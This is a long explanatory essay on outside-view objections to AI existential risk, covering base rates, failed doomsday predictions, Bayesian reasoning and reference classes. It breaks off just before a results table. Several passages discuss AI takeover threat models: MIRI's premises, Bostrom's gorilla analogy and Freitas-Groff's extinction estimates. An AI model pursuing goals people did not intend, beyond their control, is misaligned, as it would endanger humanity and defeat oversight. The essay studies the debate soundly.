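# Outside-view objections to AI risk: failed predictions, expert disagreement and trust in small communities

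## What is the outside view, and what is it said to show about AI risk?

Outside-view objections to AI risk are reasons, independent of how AI works, for doubting that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. People who raise them point to the long record of failed doomsday predictions, to disagreement among experts, or to the character of the small online community that warned about AI early on. The term "outside view" comes from the psychology of planning, where it means forecasting a project from the record of similar projects. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term with Amos Tversky, traced the idea to a textbook he tried to write in the 1970s.

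In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalled persuading Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, his team had outlined the syllabus and written a couple of chapters. He then asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, a team member and expert in curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team a little below average. The team carried on and finished the textbook eight years later, but the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then and nobody used it.

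Fox had known the history of those other teams, yet his own estimate had matched everyone else's. He had taken an inside view, which means judging a case by reasoning about its own details and causes, such as the chapters written, the chapters left and a few extra months for safety. Taking an outside view means judging the case by how similar past cases turned out, or by other evidence that does not rest on the case's own details. The similar cases form the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them, here a failure rate of 40 percent. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios. They argued that decision makers are too ready to treat each problem as unique.

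Kahneman treated the base rate as an anchor, which forecasters should adjust using what they know about the particular case. Someone guessing the height of a New York woman, for example, should begin with the average for women in the city, then guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Kahneman also called the accuracy of the forecast in his own case a fluke and refused to count it as evidence for the method.

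### How well the method works on ordinary projects

Better evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology undergraduates in Canada when they would hand in their honours theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Kahneman and Tversky had already named this the planning fallacy, the tendency of people to expect their own project to go to plan while knowing that most projects like it have run late.

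In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. Students who received no prompt predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments, but this made almost no difference, and they predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. Predictions improved when students connected their past experience to the current task. A third group worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60 percent of them finished by the predicted time, against 29 percent of the students without a prompt.

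So the outside view removed the bias but did not make the individual forecasts more accurate. The students now guessed too long about as often as too short, and the typical miss stayed at about two days. Students who had simply assumed their usual finishing time would have been far too pessimistic. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to forecast somebody else's completion time, the observers relied more on past experience and overestimated. A base rate makes forecasts roughly right on average, but does little to identify which cases will depart from that average.

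### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Kahneman's advice to start from the base rate and then adjust has an exact form in Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability given to a claim before the evidence in question comes in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and evidence E, the rule reads:

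P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose it rains on one day in five, so the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4. A neighbour who reads the forecast takes an umbrella on 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones, so her umbrella has a likelihood ratio of 4. Seeing her carry it multiplies the odds by 4, giving an even chance of rain.

The prior in this example is a base rate that anyone could work out by counting. No such count is readily available for a claim about a technology that does not yet exist, and people can disagree widely about which past cases to include.

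### The risk and the people who first pressed it

AI existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine that exceeded human intelligence could pursue goals that people did not intend, and that people might be unable to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the problem, listed five premises behind the worry in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The first is that a system can grow more capable without growing more benevolent. The second is that more computational ability brings more power, and the third is that this ability can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. The fourth is that companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous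 agents that maximize an objective. The fifth is that human empathy depends partly on features of the brain that a general problem-solver could do without. MIRI said that giving up any one of these premises would make it much more sympathetic to its critics.

The early AI-risk community consists of the writers, researchers and donors who took up this risk before most AI researchers did. They gathered around MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well that he started in 2009, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The community never had a clear boundary, and by 2017 MIRI could point to sympathetic figures such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI. Its members knew the outside view well and taught it. *Planning Fallacy*,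 an essay on LessWrong, tells readers to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and to accept the "hideously long" answer.

### The visitors in robes

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski applied the outside view to the community itself in a talk in Zagreb subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). In it he asks the audience to imagine visitors in strange robes at the door who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of conversation the listener finds their case ironclad. But the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and the listener recognizes all the signs of a cult from experience. Cegłowski advises trusting that experience, even though the visitors will have a brilliant argument for ignoring it, because he considers that argument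 part of the inside view too.

Cegłowski had a personal reason for the advice. As a young man he used to drive home through the Vermont forest listening to conspiracy theorists on late-night radio, and he would arrive half convinced that aliens were about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade. The essayist Scott Alexander had reached the same conclusion about himself after reading a series of crank histories. Each one convinced him, and so did each rebuttal, even though the histories contradicted one another. Alexander called his resulting distrust of persuasive arguments "epistemic learned helplessness". Cegłowski says many believers in AI risk are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue anybody, which makes him wary of being persuaded by them.

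Cegłowski also thinks the technical arguments are silly, and spends about half the talk on them. His outside argument is for listeners who aren't persuaded by his technical rebuttals. He describes believers who promise immortality, warn of doom, call for immediate action and need money. They multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and give each other more credit the more outlandish their ideas become.

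Part of this list has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Cegłowski introduces it by asking what kind of person the belief turns you into, and his complaints about megalomania in Silicon Valley are about the effects of the belief, which can make people insufferable even if it is true. MIRI replied similarly that nobody would set a nuclear security budget based on how much they liked the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the chain reaction.

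### Four objections, and what each is evidence of

What remains of the case, in Cegłowski's version and in others, contains four separate objections.

The argument from failed predictions is that many people have predicted the end of the world and it has not ended, so a new prediction should start with a low probability. MIRI read Cegłowski as making this argument by invoking the history of millenarianism, the belief that a radical transformation of the world is near. MIRI accepted that most millenarians had been wrong and had often harmed themselves by acting on the belief.

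The robes stand for a different objection, that the source is untrustworthy. A community could be insular, odd and flattered by its own conclusions without a single failed prophecy behind it. Whether its members forecast badly is a separate question, which can be checked by comparing their dated predictions with what happened. Cegłowski makes little use of such records. He complains instead that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", which no experiment possible at the time could test. The last objection is based on expert disagreement. If people who build AI, or generalists who do well in forecasting tournaments, think the danger is low, an outsider needs some reason to side with those who think it is high.

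A sceptic can lose one of these arguments and keep the others, but cannot simply multiply their weights together. Bayes' rule allows likelihood ratios to be multiplied only when each one takes account of the evidence already counted. A group that expects the end of the world looks strange largely because of that expectation, so a sceptic who lowers the claim's probability once for the prophecy and again for the strangeness counts the same fact twice.

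The objections also differ in what they are evidence about. Failed predictions bear on the claim, because statements of this type have seldom been true. The robes and a poor forecasting record bear on the people making it. Suppose the neighbour turns out to take her umbrella every morning, whatever the sky looks like. Its likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the chance of rain drops from 50 percent back to 20, not to zero. For the umbrella to count against rain, she would have to carry it more often on dry days than on wet ones. In the same way, discrediting the advocates of AI risk removes whatever their conviction had added and returns the listener to the prior. To go lower, a critic would have to show that such people are more likely to raise an alarm when there is no danger than when there is.

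Returning to the prior in effect refutes the UFO prediction, because the only reason to expect a UFO in two years' time was the word of the people predicting it. The same is true of AI risk only if the case for it rests entirely on its advocates' word.

MIRI made a related point with an example of two clowns, one who says that 2+2=4 and one who says that 2+2=5. Attacking them for being clowns works equally well against both, while showing that a statement implies 0=1 works only against the one who is wrong. MIRI wanted critics to use arguments of the latter kind, which succeed more often against false claims than against true ones. It granted that a weird or crankish appearance is some evidence against an idea. But it held that argument "screens off" authority, meaning that once a listener has examined the reasons, the appearance of the person offering them should hardly matter, just as a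 neighbour's umbrella stops mattering as evidence of rain once you have looked out of the window.

That reply works for a listener who can reliably tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and Cegłowski's complaint is that he can't. In an invented example, a claim has a prior probability of 1 percent, and clever people can convince a listener with 90 percent of sound arguments and 60 percent of unsound ones. For him, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise his probability to about 1.5 percent. A better judge, who accepts as many sound arguments but only 9 percent of unsound ones, has a ratio of 10, so being convinced by the same case should raise his probability to about 9 percent. Neither Cegłowski nor MIRI offers any measurement of which listener the ordinary educated person resembles, and it is hard to see how they could on a question where nobody can run the decisive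 experiment.

MIRI's other examples are weaker than they look. It says that someone who bet against the Wright brothers because earlier attempts to fly had failed would have lost, and that the same kind of sceptic would have dismissed the crop scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives. But these men are famous because they succeeded. Someone who bet against every would-be aviator before 1903 would have done very well, and low odds on saving a billion lives would have been right for nearly everyone who promised to do it. MIRI's argument about the consequences of such mistakes is stronger. A rule that misses every "first" does little harm when ideas can be tested easily and safely, because the test corrects the mistake. The same rule can be ruinous when they can't, so long odds are a poor reason to stop investigating.

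### One label for many methods

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that the term had once meant forecasting from a reference class and now covered almost anything. From memories of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people called the outside view: extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to the majority, or distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He put one researcher's model of when advanced AI would arrive on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

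Kokotajlo worried that people who call a hunch "the outside view" imply that it has the same experimental support as the use of reference classes. He wanted people to drop the term for good and name the specific method they were using. He did not object to the methods themselves, and thought that even distrusting an idea because it seems weird was appropriate in some situations.

One reviewer on LessWrong thought this went much too far. The reviewer wrote that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" as well, and that people were supposed to set a word aside only temporarily, to work out what they meant by it. In the reviewer's experience, the slogan had made conversations worse. Kokotajlo called the moderate version sensible but stood by the strong one, noting that other people had found the slogan helpful. Another commenter defended the pair of terms on different grounds, saying that outside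 reasoning means treating patterns as evidence, while inside reasoning means examining mechanisms and tracing causes. The commenter considered the labels useful for keeping track of an argument's purpose, without implying that either kind of reasoning is better.

That defence is persuasive up to a point, and all four objections to AI risk are outside views in the commenter's sense. But Kokotajlo's complaint still applies to the evidence behind them. Only the argument from failed predictions uses the method Kahneman recommended, and its past cases are far less alike than one student's homework assignments. Of the other three, distrust of the robed visitors is what Kokotajlo calls the "anti-weirdness heuristic", marking down a group with a poor record is a kind of bias correction, and siding with the experts is deference. Each of these may be sound, but the experiments on late theses and computer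 tutorials did not test them.

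## How much does the record of failed doomsday predictions count against a new one?

Many people have predicted a catastrophe by a specific date and been wrong. A sceptic can treat these predictions as a reference class and use their failures to roughly estimate the probability that the next warning is right. The reliability of that estimate depends on which warnings are included and why each one failed.

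### A flood, a famine and a date bug

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, told her followers that a great flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would collect them the day before. She believed aliens had told her this by guiding her hand as she wrote. To prepare, her followers removed all metal from their clothes and practised a password. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on the 21st Martin said she had received a new message, that God had spared the world because her group had spread so much light.

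Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, had joined the group posing as believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), their book about it, reported that the disappointed members kept their faith and began eagerly seeking converts, though they had shown little interest in recruiting before. The book became the classic evidence that a failed prophecy can strengthen belief. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined the researchers' own notes and found nearly the opposite. The group had sought converts for months before the date. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and her following dissolved. The researchers had also meddled. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and Martin produced her message about the light only after he had mocked her first excuse, walked out, and returned to say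 his doubts were gone.

The prophecy was false on either account, but Kelly's findings weaken the popular idea that doomsday believers never learn. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), argued that such groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replied that two of Melton's five examples had collapsed immediately and a third had lost many members, and that scholars tend to study the groups that are still around. If so, lists of failed prophecies probably miss many made by groups that vanished, and false alarms are even more common than the lists suggest.

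The biologist Paul Ehrlich had far better credentials than Martin. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in that decade killed far fewer. Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), reports that the world's population grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, while the yearly death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people to 8. It also reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries dropped from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024.

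Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 Simon let him pick $1,000 worth of any raw materials, and Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if their combined price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Metal prices swing widely from one decade to the next, so the bet is weaker evidence against Ehrlich than the figures on food and mortality.

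The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in many computer programs. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Some people expected banks, power grids and air traffic control to fail at midnight on New Year's Eve. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by most estimates, and very little went wrong on the day. But the fault was real, and in Sheffield, England, it caused a hospital computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

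### A century of technological apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, argues that fears like Ehrlich's form a series. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, he dates its start to the First World War. Some intellectuals had worried in the 19th century that coal would run out, but the public took no notice. After 1918, writers and statesmen across the West expected the next war to destroy civilization. People later feared that nuclear bombs would do so through explosive force, then through permanent fallout, then through a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities blocked the sun. The series also includes fears about overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution and global warming, and he counts AI as the latest.

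Landau-Taylor describes these fears as growing in a similar way. Careful thinkers describe a process that would be fatal if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound given their assumptions. Some of them then present a vivid scenario in which it happens within a decade or two, with much weaker support. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenario without the caveats. If the apocalypse hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest, generally without anyone having refuted the original argument.

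Landau-Taylor picked famous fears and did not count how many warnings of all kinds came true, so his essay shows a pattern but does not give a base rate. Some of his verdicts are also too quick. For example, he treats nuclear winter as more or less discredited, though climate scientists still argue over how severe it would be. He does not claim that the series settles the question of AI. He thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits and demand an argument with no missing steps, because the public's appetite for such stories leads people to accept weak ones.

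Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traces the pattern much further back. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books on robotics: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly one, and the remaking of human beings in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), his chief examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both expected people to upload their minds into machines, live forever and bring back the dead as simulations. They relied on evolution to bring this about, as the ancient writers had relied on God.

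In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci asked what reason there was to believe the newest apocalyptic vision when none had yet come true. He granted that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike a visionary relying on a dream, could point to measurable progress in hardware and software. But he was writing in 2018, when his examples of that progress were warehouse robots and software that suggested email replies, and the leap from those to godlike machines looked enormous to him.

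Geraci's comparison fits people who hope AI will bring salvation better than people who expect it to kill everyone. In a later book, excerpted in ThePrint, he separates apocalyptic belief, in which a better world follows the end of this one, from Hollywood films in which the world simply ends. A warning that predicts only extinction belongs with the films. The hope and the fear can overlap, and Landau-Taylor describes Yudkowsky as expecting a permanent utopia if researchers manage to align a superhuman AI's goals with human ones. Even a close resemblance would explain only how a belief might spread without being true, which would justify giving less weight to the belief's popularity but not to other evidence for it.

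### What fifty failures are worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied a simple way to turn a run of failures into a probability. Suppose that each warning of a certain type has the same unknown chance of being right and that, before seeing any results, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If *s* out of *n* past warnings were right, then:

P(next warning is right) = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

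If 50 warnings have all failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 52 chance of coming true, or about 2 percent. The rule never gives zero, because 50 failures are compatible with a small chance that the next warning is right. A 2 percent chance of something that could kill everyone would also be alarming.

A probability of 1/52 is odds of 1 to 51. Specific evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 10 to 51, or a probability of about 16 percent. A ratio of 100 would raise the probability to about 66 percent. So even if a poor record makes a new warning improbable at first, good evidence can still change that conclusion.

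The figure of 50 is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. With 10 failures, the starting probability is 8 percent, and the same tenfold evidence raises it to 48 percent. With 500 failures, it rises from 0.2 to 2 percent. Anyone who uses the rule must decide whether a sect that names a new date every few years has failed once or many times, and whether the famine Ehrlich predicted and the resource shortages forecast in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which he endorsed, are two failures or one. Counting every headline as a separate trial exaggerates the evidence, because warnings that share assumptions tend to fail together.

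The rule's assumptions are doubtful too. It gives the very first warning an even chance of being right, which is far too generous for a prediction that the world is about to end. It also assumes that the chance of being right doesn't change over time. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post written to answer the argument from failed predictions, objects that people can do more damage as weapons advance from clubs to gunpowder to nuclear arsenals, and that the "blast radius" of technology must eventually cover the whole Earth. Landau-Taylor, though sceptical, accepts the trend and says in Palladium that we are surely closer to such a disaster than people were in 1918. But he points out that the trend doesn't show whether to expect it in five years or five hundred. The trend is therefore a reason to distrust a base rate drawn mostly from earlier centuries, but it doesn't provide a better one.

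A sceptic should count the record only once, whatever starting odds she chooses. Suppose she starts at 1 to 51, reads the case for AI risk, and then discounts it because people who make such cases are always wrong. If this second discount is as large as the first, her odds before any specific evidence fall to 1 to 2,601. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten then brings her to less than half a percent, when it should have brought her to 16 percent. Similarly, if she trusts Yudkowsky's forecasts less because of an early prediction about nanotechnology, she should leave that prediction out of the 50 failed predictions.

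It is harder to say what deserves a likelihood ratio of 10, because credentials, calculations and the agreement of clever people have accompanied many false alarms. Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist, and a more sympathetic obituary, Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, recalls that his warnings seemed at least plausible at the time and that older scientists had issued similar ones. *The Limits to Growth* used a quantitative model. Such support should by itself move the odds only modestly.

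Correct predictions along the way are better evidence. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who predicts the end of the world must show how the prediction differs from all the failed ones, and why that difference should earn trust. The essay says climate scientists pass this test, citing a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly projected warming, and 10 matched the observed rate. Correct predictions could make a model of famine or machine intelligence more credible in the same way, long before anyone learned whether its worst case was right.

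### Nobody survives to record a correct extinction prediction

Even a complete list of warnings could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. *Memetic Judo #1* calls this survivorship bias. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) worked out the general problem in *Anthropic Shadow*, a paper about asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and other natural catastrophes. A history written by survivors understates the frequency of any event that tends to leave no survivors, and the error is larger for deadlier events.

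In a thought experiment, 100 planets each have an even chance of suffering a certain catastrophe. It strikes 50 of them and kills everyone on 45. Historians remain on 55 planets, and only 5 of those planets have the catastrophe in their records. Historians who pooled these records and took them at face value would put the risk at 9 percent, when it was 50 percent. In the paper's notation, if *P* is the true probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that it kills everyone when it happens, the probability estimated from the survivors' records is *P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*).

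Any historian alive to check past predictions of total extinction will find that none came true, however good or bad the predictions were. But most of the warnings on the usual lists were about disasters that would have left survivors. Martin's flood was to strike North America. Ehrlich's famine would have killed hundreds of millions but left billions alive to confirm his prediction, and a worldwide computer failure would have left even more witnesses. If 40 of the 50 warnings were of this survivable type, and the sceptic excludes the other 10, Laplace's rule gives a starting probability of 1/42 instead of 1/52, or 2.4 percent instead of 1.9 percent.

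Even the 10 discarded warnings may deserve some weight, because people can often find out afterwards why a disaster did not happen. The fear that radioactive fallout would sterilize the planet did not come true, for reasons other than luck. Nobody built the bombs that were supposed to cause it, and weather spreads fallout far too unevenly to cover the globe. The absence of nuclear war is less reassuring, because there were several near misses during the Cold War and it is very hard to tell from a peaceful outcome whether the danger was small or the world was lucky.

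Philosophers also disagree about whether survivors should ignore the fact that they survived. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, yet he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If Leslie is right, a species that outlives many supposed threats learns something about how deadly they were. On either view, observation selection removes at most a small part of the objection, and it provides no evidence for a new warning.

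### Warnings that people acted on

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can later be miscounted as a failed prediction. The warning about the ozone layer is the clearest example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a worse loss than the models of the time had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, manufacturers found substitutes, and the layer has begun to recover.

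The problem with this reply is that every failed prophet can use it. Martin did so in her message about the light, when she claimed that her group had prevented the flood. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, finds a similar structure in public talk about climate change and AI, where people portray catastrophe as inevitable yet avoidable if everyone acts now. Someone who speaks this way can explain the outcome whether or not the catastrophe happens.

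Independent evidence can help show whether people averted a predicted disaster or it was never likely to happen. With ozone, scientists measured the damage before governments removed the cause, so we don't have to rely on the chemists' word that the threat was real. The evidence on Y2K is less clear. Countries that had prepared much less than the United States, including Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. Much of the money may have gone on faults that engineers could have fixed cheaply as they appeared, although the less-prepared countries also benefited from software that others had already repaired. The claim that action averted the disaster does very little to defend Ehrlich's prediction. Farmers with modern technology raised the food supply, but he had said that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

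Suppose that a careful review of the 50 warnings found 5 in which the danger was real and people averted it. Laplace's rule would then put the chance that the next warning describes a real danger at 6/52, or 11.5 percent, and evidence favouring a real danger by ten to one would raise it to 57 percent. This reply weakens the objection far more than observation selection does, provided that someone can document the 5 cases. The chance that the disaster will happen would still start at 1/52, since none of the 50 did. But that figure would be low partly because people acted on earlier warnings, so a sceptic could not use it as a reason to ignore the next one.

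### Warnings of smaller disasters

Some warnings about technology have been right. Leó Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, shortly after Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Szilárd saw that a bomb might follow, so he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret and later urged other physicists not to publish their results. In 1939 experiments, including one of his own, showed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. That year he helped to write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. In 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs.

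Will Petillo, a contributor to *Memetic Judo #1*, draws a much stronger conclusion from cases of this type. He considers only doomsday claims that had wide support among relevant experts, and lists four: overpopulation, ozone, climate change and nuclear war. He scores the first as false and the other three as true or probably true, with global cooperation holding off the worst. From this he concludes that such claims usually describe real threats to human existence. Petillo admits that he worked from memory and that his scoring is subjective. His conclusion also goes beyond what his list shows, since a danger can be real and very serious without threatening humanity's existence, and he gives no evidence that any of the three would have ended it.

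Lists of correct warnings have the same weakness as lists of failed ones, because somebody chose the examples. Szilárd's warning could be set against that of S. Dillon Ripley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, who according to Reason predicted in 1970 that at least three quarters of all animal species would be extinct by 1995. The cases of Szilárd and the ozone chemists prove that specialists' warnings are sometimes sound, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all. To learn how often such warnings are sound, we would also have to count the failed ones like Ripley's.

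These cases also leave the objection strongest against the largest claims. Molina and Rowland described damage to one layer of the atmosphere, and Szilárd worried in the 1930s about a terrible weapon in German hands. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor credits some people between the wars with foreseeing that aircraft would bomb whole cities. The former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin went further, saying that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century. These warnings were good reason to expect serious harm, but not the end of civilization.

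By 1950, Szilárd had perhaps the best record of anyone alive on what nuclear physics could do. That year he drew public attention to the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon built to spread fallout that would stay lethal for years, and many people came to fear that a war would kill all life on Earth. Landau-Taylor judges that fear to have been unfounded.

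## Which past cases is advanced AI comparable to?

Failed doomsday predictions are only one class of past cases to which a warning about AI can be compared. Advanced AI is also a new technology. If it becomes smarter than people, its arrival will resemble that of a more capable species, and if it speeds up the economy, it will resemble the spread of farming or factories. These classes have very different base rates for catastrophe, so a forecaster who follows Kahneman's advice to start from the base rate still has to choose which class to use.

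Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which cases to compare something to the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated it with John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is wondering whether to move to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine Englishmen in ten but helps nine tuberculosis patients in ten. Smith belongs to both groups, so whether he should move depends on which one he judges by.

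An obvious remedy is to look only at English tuberculosis patients. The 20th-century philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach made this a general rule, recommending the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But each extra detail leaves fewer cases to count, and a class that matched Smith in every respect would include no one else.

People who define probability as a frequency face this difficulty directly, since they have to say which group the frequency is measured in. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects the other main theories of probability, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. Someone who is 70 percent confident that Smith will recover still has to explain why 70 percent is reasonable, and her explanation will usually appeal to some group of patients.

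According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small across a large set of predictions, even though they can't solve it for any individual one. That is good enough for an insurer with thousands of customers. But a forecast of what happens when people first build a machine more capable than themselves is an individual prediction, so these tools can't solve the problem for it.

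### Inventions, species and economies

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to put numbers on several of these comparisons, and believed he was the first to do so. He looked for base rates that might apply to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of intellectual work. He used five reference classes to estimate the chance that such an AI would cause human extinction: past inventions, newly arrived species, other alleged threats to human survival, existing AI systems and defective consumer products.

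Past inventions are the most natural class, and they have never killed everyone. To get a probability from a run of zeros, Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule:

P(next invention causes extinction) = (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of inventions that once seemed threatening and *s* is the number that caused extinction, which is zero. Ten such inventions would give an estimated extinction risk of 4.5 percent, and 80 would give 0.6 percent. Laplace's own rule would give 8.3 and 1.2 percent, so the choice of rule nearly doubles the estimate. Freitas-Groff acknowledged that these estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption and on a subjective list of threatening inventions.

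The comparison with species is more alarming, and people worried about AI have used it for years. Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. Freitas-Groff looked up what happened to other animals when humans arrived and found that about half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out. If that share is a fair guide to the risk to any one species, the risk to humanity is about 50 percent.

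But humans may be the wrong example of a clever newcomer. There are eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, the other seven had never driven any species extinct. The extinction rate falls to 6.25 percent when averaged over all eight, and to 0.11 percent when averaged over about 450 primate species. These averages and the humans-only rate count the same extinctions and differ only in how many of our harmless relatives are included. Freitas-Groff also counted invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to an island without being especially clever. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters made no difference.

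Animals mostly died out through hunting, disease and habitat loss, and an AI might have no reason to cause any of these. Freitas-Groff replied that these are all examples of a species expanding into an environment without regard for its neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. He was unsure whether the resulting estimates were too high or too low. They could be too high because people can design AI, a kind of control that mammoths never had over humans. They could be too low because an AI might improve itself until the gap in ability was much wider than any between animals. He also cited the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

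The economist Robin Hanson used an even smaller class of past cases. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modelled the world economy as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry spread. Farming sped up growth about 280 times, and industry sped it up another 60 times. If a new era brought a jump within that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson took this as weak evidence that such an era might begin within a century.

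Two jumps are a very small sample, and the figures for prehistoric output are largely guesswork. Hanson's reference class is also about how fast the economy might change, and provides little evidence about whether anybody would survive it. Humanity came through both earlier transitions, but farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across much of the world, so how reassuring that record is depends on whether people will resemble the farmers or the hunter-gatherers.

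### What happens when someone averages the classes

Freitas-Groff combined estimates from several reference classes. He started by weighting the estimates equally, gave less weight to those that largely repeated each other, and sometimes adjusted the weights by intuition. He gave the most weight to the species class and the next most to other extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and engineered diseases. He thought the remaining classes were much less informative. He published the weights in a spreadsheet and invited readers to change them.

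He then averaged the estimates in two ways. The arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. The geometric mean works on odds, and multiplies them together after raising each to the power of its weight:

arithmetic mean: *p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

geometric mean: odds = (odds₁)^*w*₁ × (odds₂)^*w*₂ × …

The weights add up to 1 in both cases. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest estimate. The table gives his results for the chance of extinction over 50 years.

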